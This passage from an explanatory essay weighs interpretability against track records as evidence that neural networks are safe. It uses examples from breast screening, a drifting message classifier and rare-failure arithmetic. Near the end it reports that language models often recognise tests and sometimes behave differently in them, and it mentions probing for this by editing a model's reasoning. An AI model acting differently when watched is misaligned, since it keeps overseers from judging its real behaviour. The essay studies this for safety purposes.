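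Behavioural methods can also improve. Nanda suggests asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies, or editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to methods it could test on current ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes as a simple, boring technique that works.

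### Rare failures, changing conditions and tests

The rarer the feared failure, the less a track record is worth. MASAI could compare interval cancers because they affected between one and two women in 1,000, but no trial can measure a failure rate of one in a billion. Understanding the network does not easily make up for this missing evidence. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that their explanation of a network is correct, and that the network fails once in 10,000 uses if they are wrong. The chance of failure in a single use is then at least 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, even if the network never fails when they are right. To get down to one in a billion, they would have to be 99.999% sure of the explanation. Such certainty may be possible for a short conventional program, but not for a deep network with today's tools.

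A track record is also weaker evidence when conditions change. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a classifier on Telegram messages from January 2026 and had it give a set of possible answers for each message, intended to include the correct one 90% of the time. The sets did so 93% of the time in January but only 82% by May. Regular checks on newly labelled messages would have revealed the decline without anyone needing to understand how the classifier worked, but only after the decline had begun. A late warning may be acceptable when sorting messages but could be useless on an aircraft.

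Amodei's argument is weak for breast screening, because the network receives the same kind of X-ray in a trial as in ordinary use, with nothing to indicate a test. It is stronger for language models, which often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them. For those models, records from real use are better evidence than tests, but they are still weak evidence of how a model would behave in a situation that has not yet come up.
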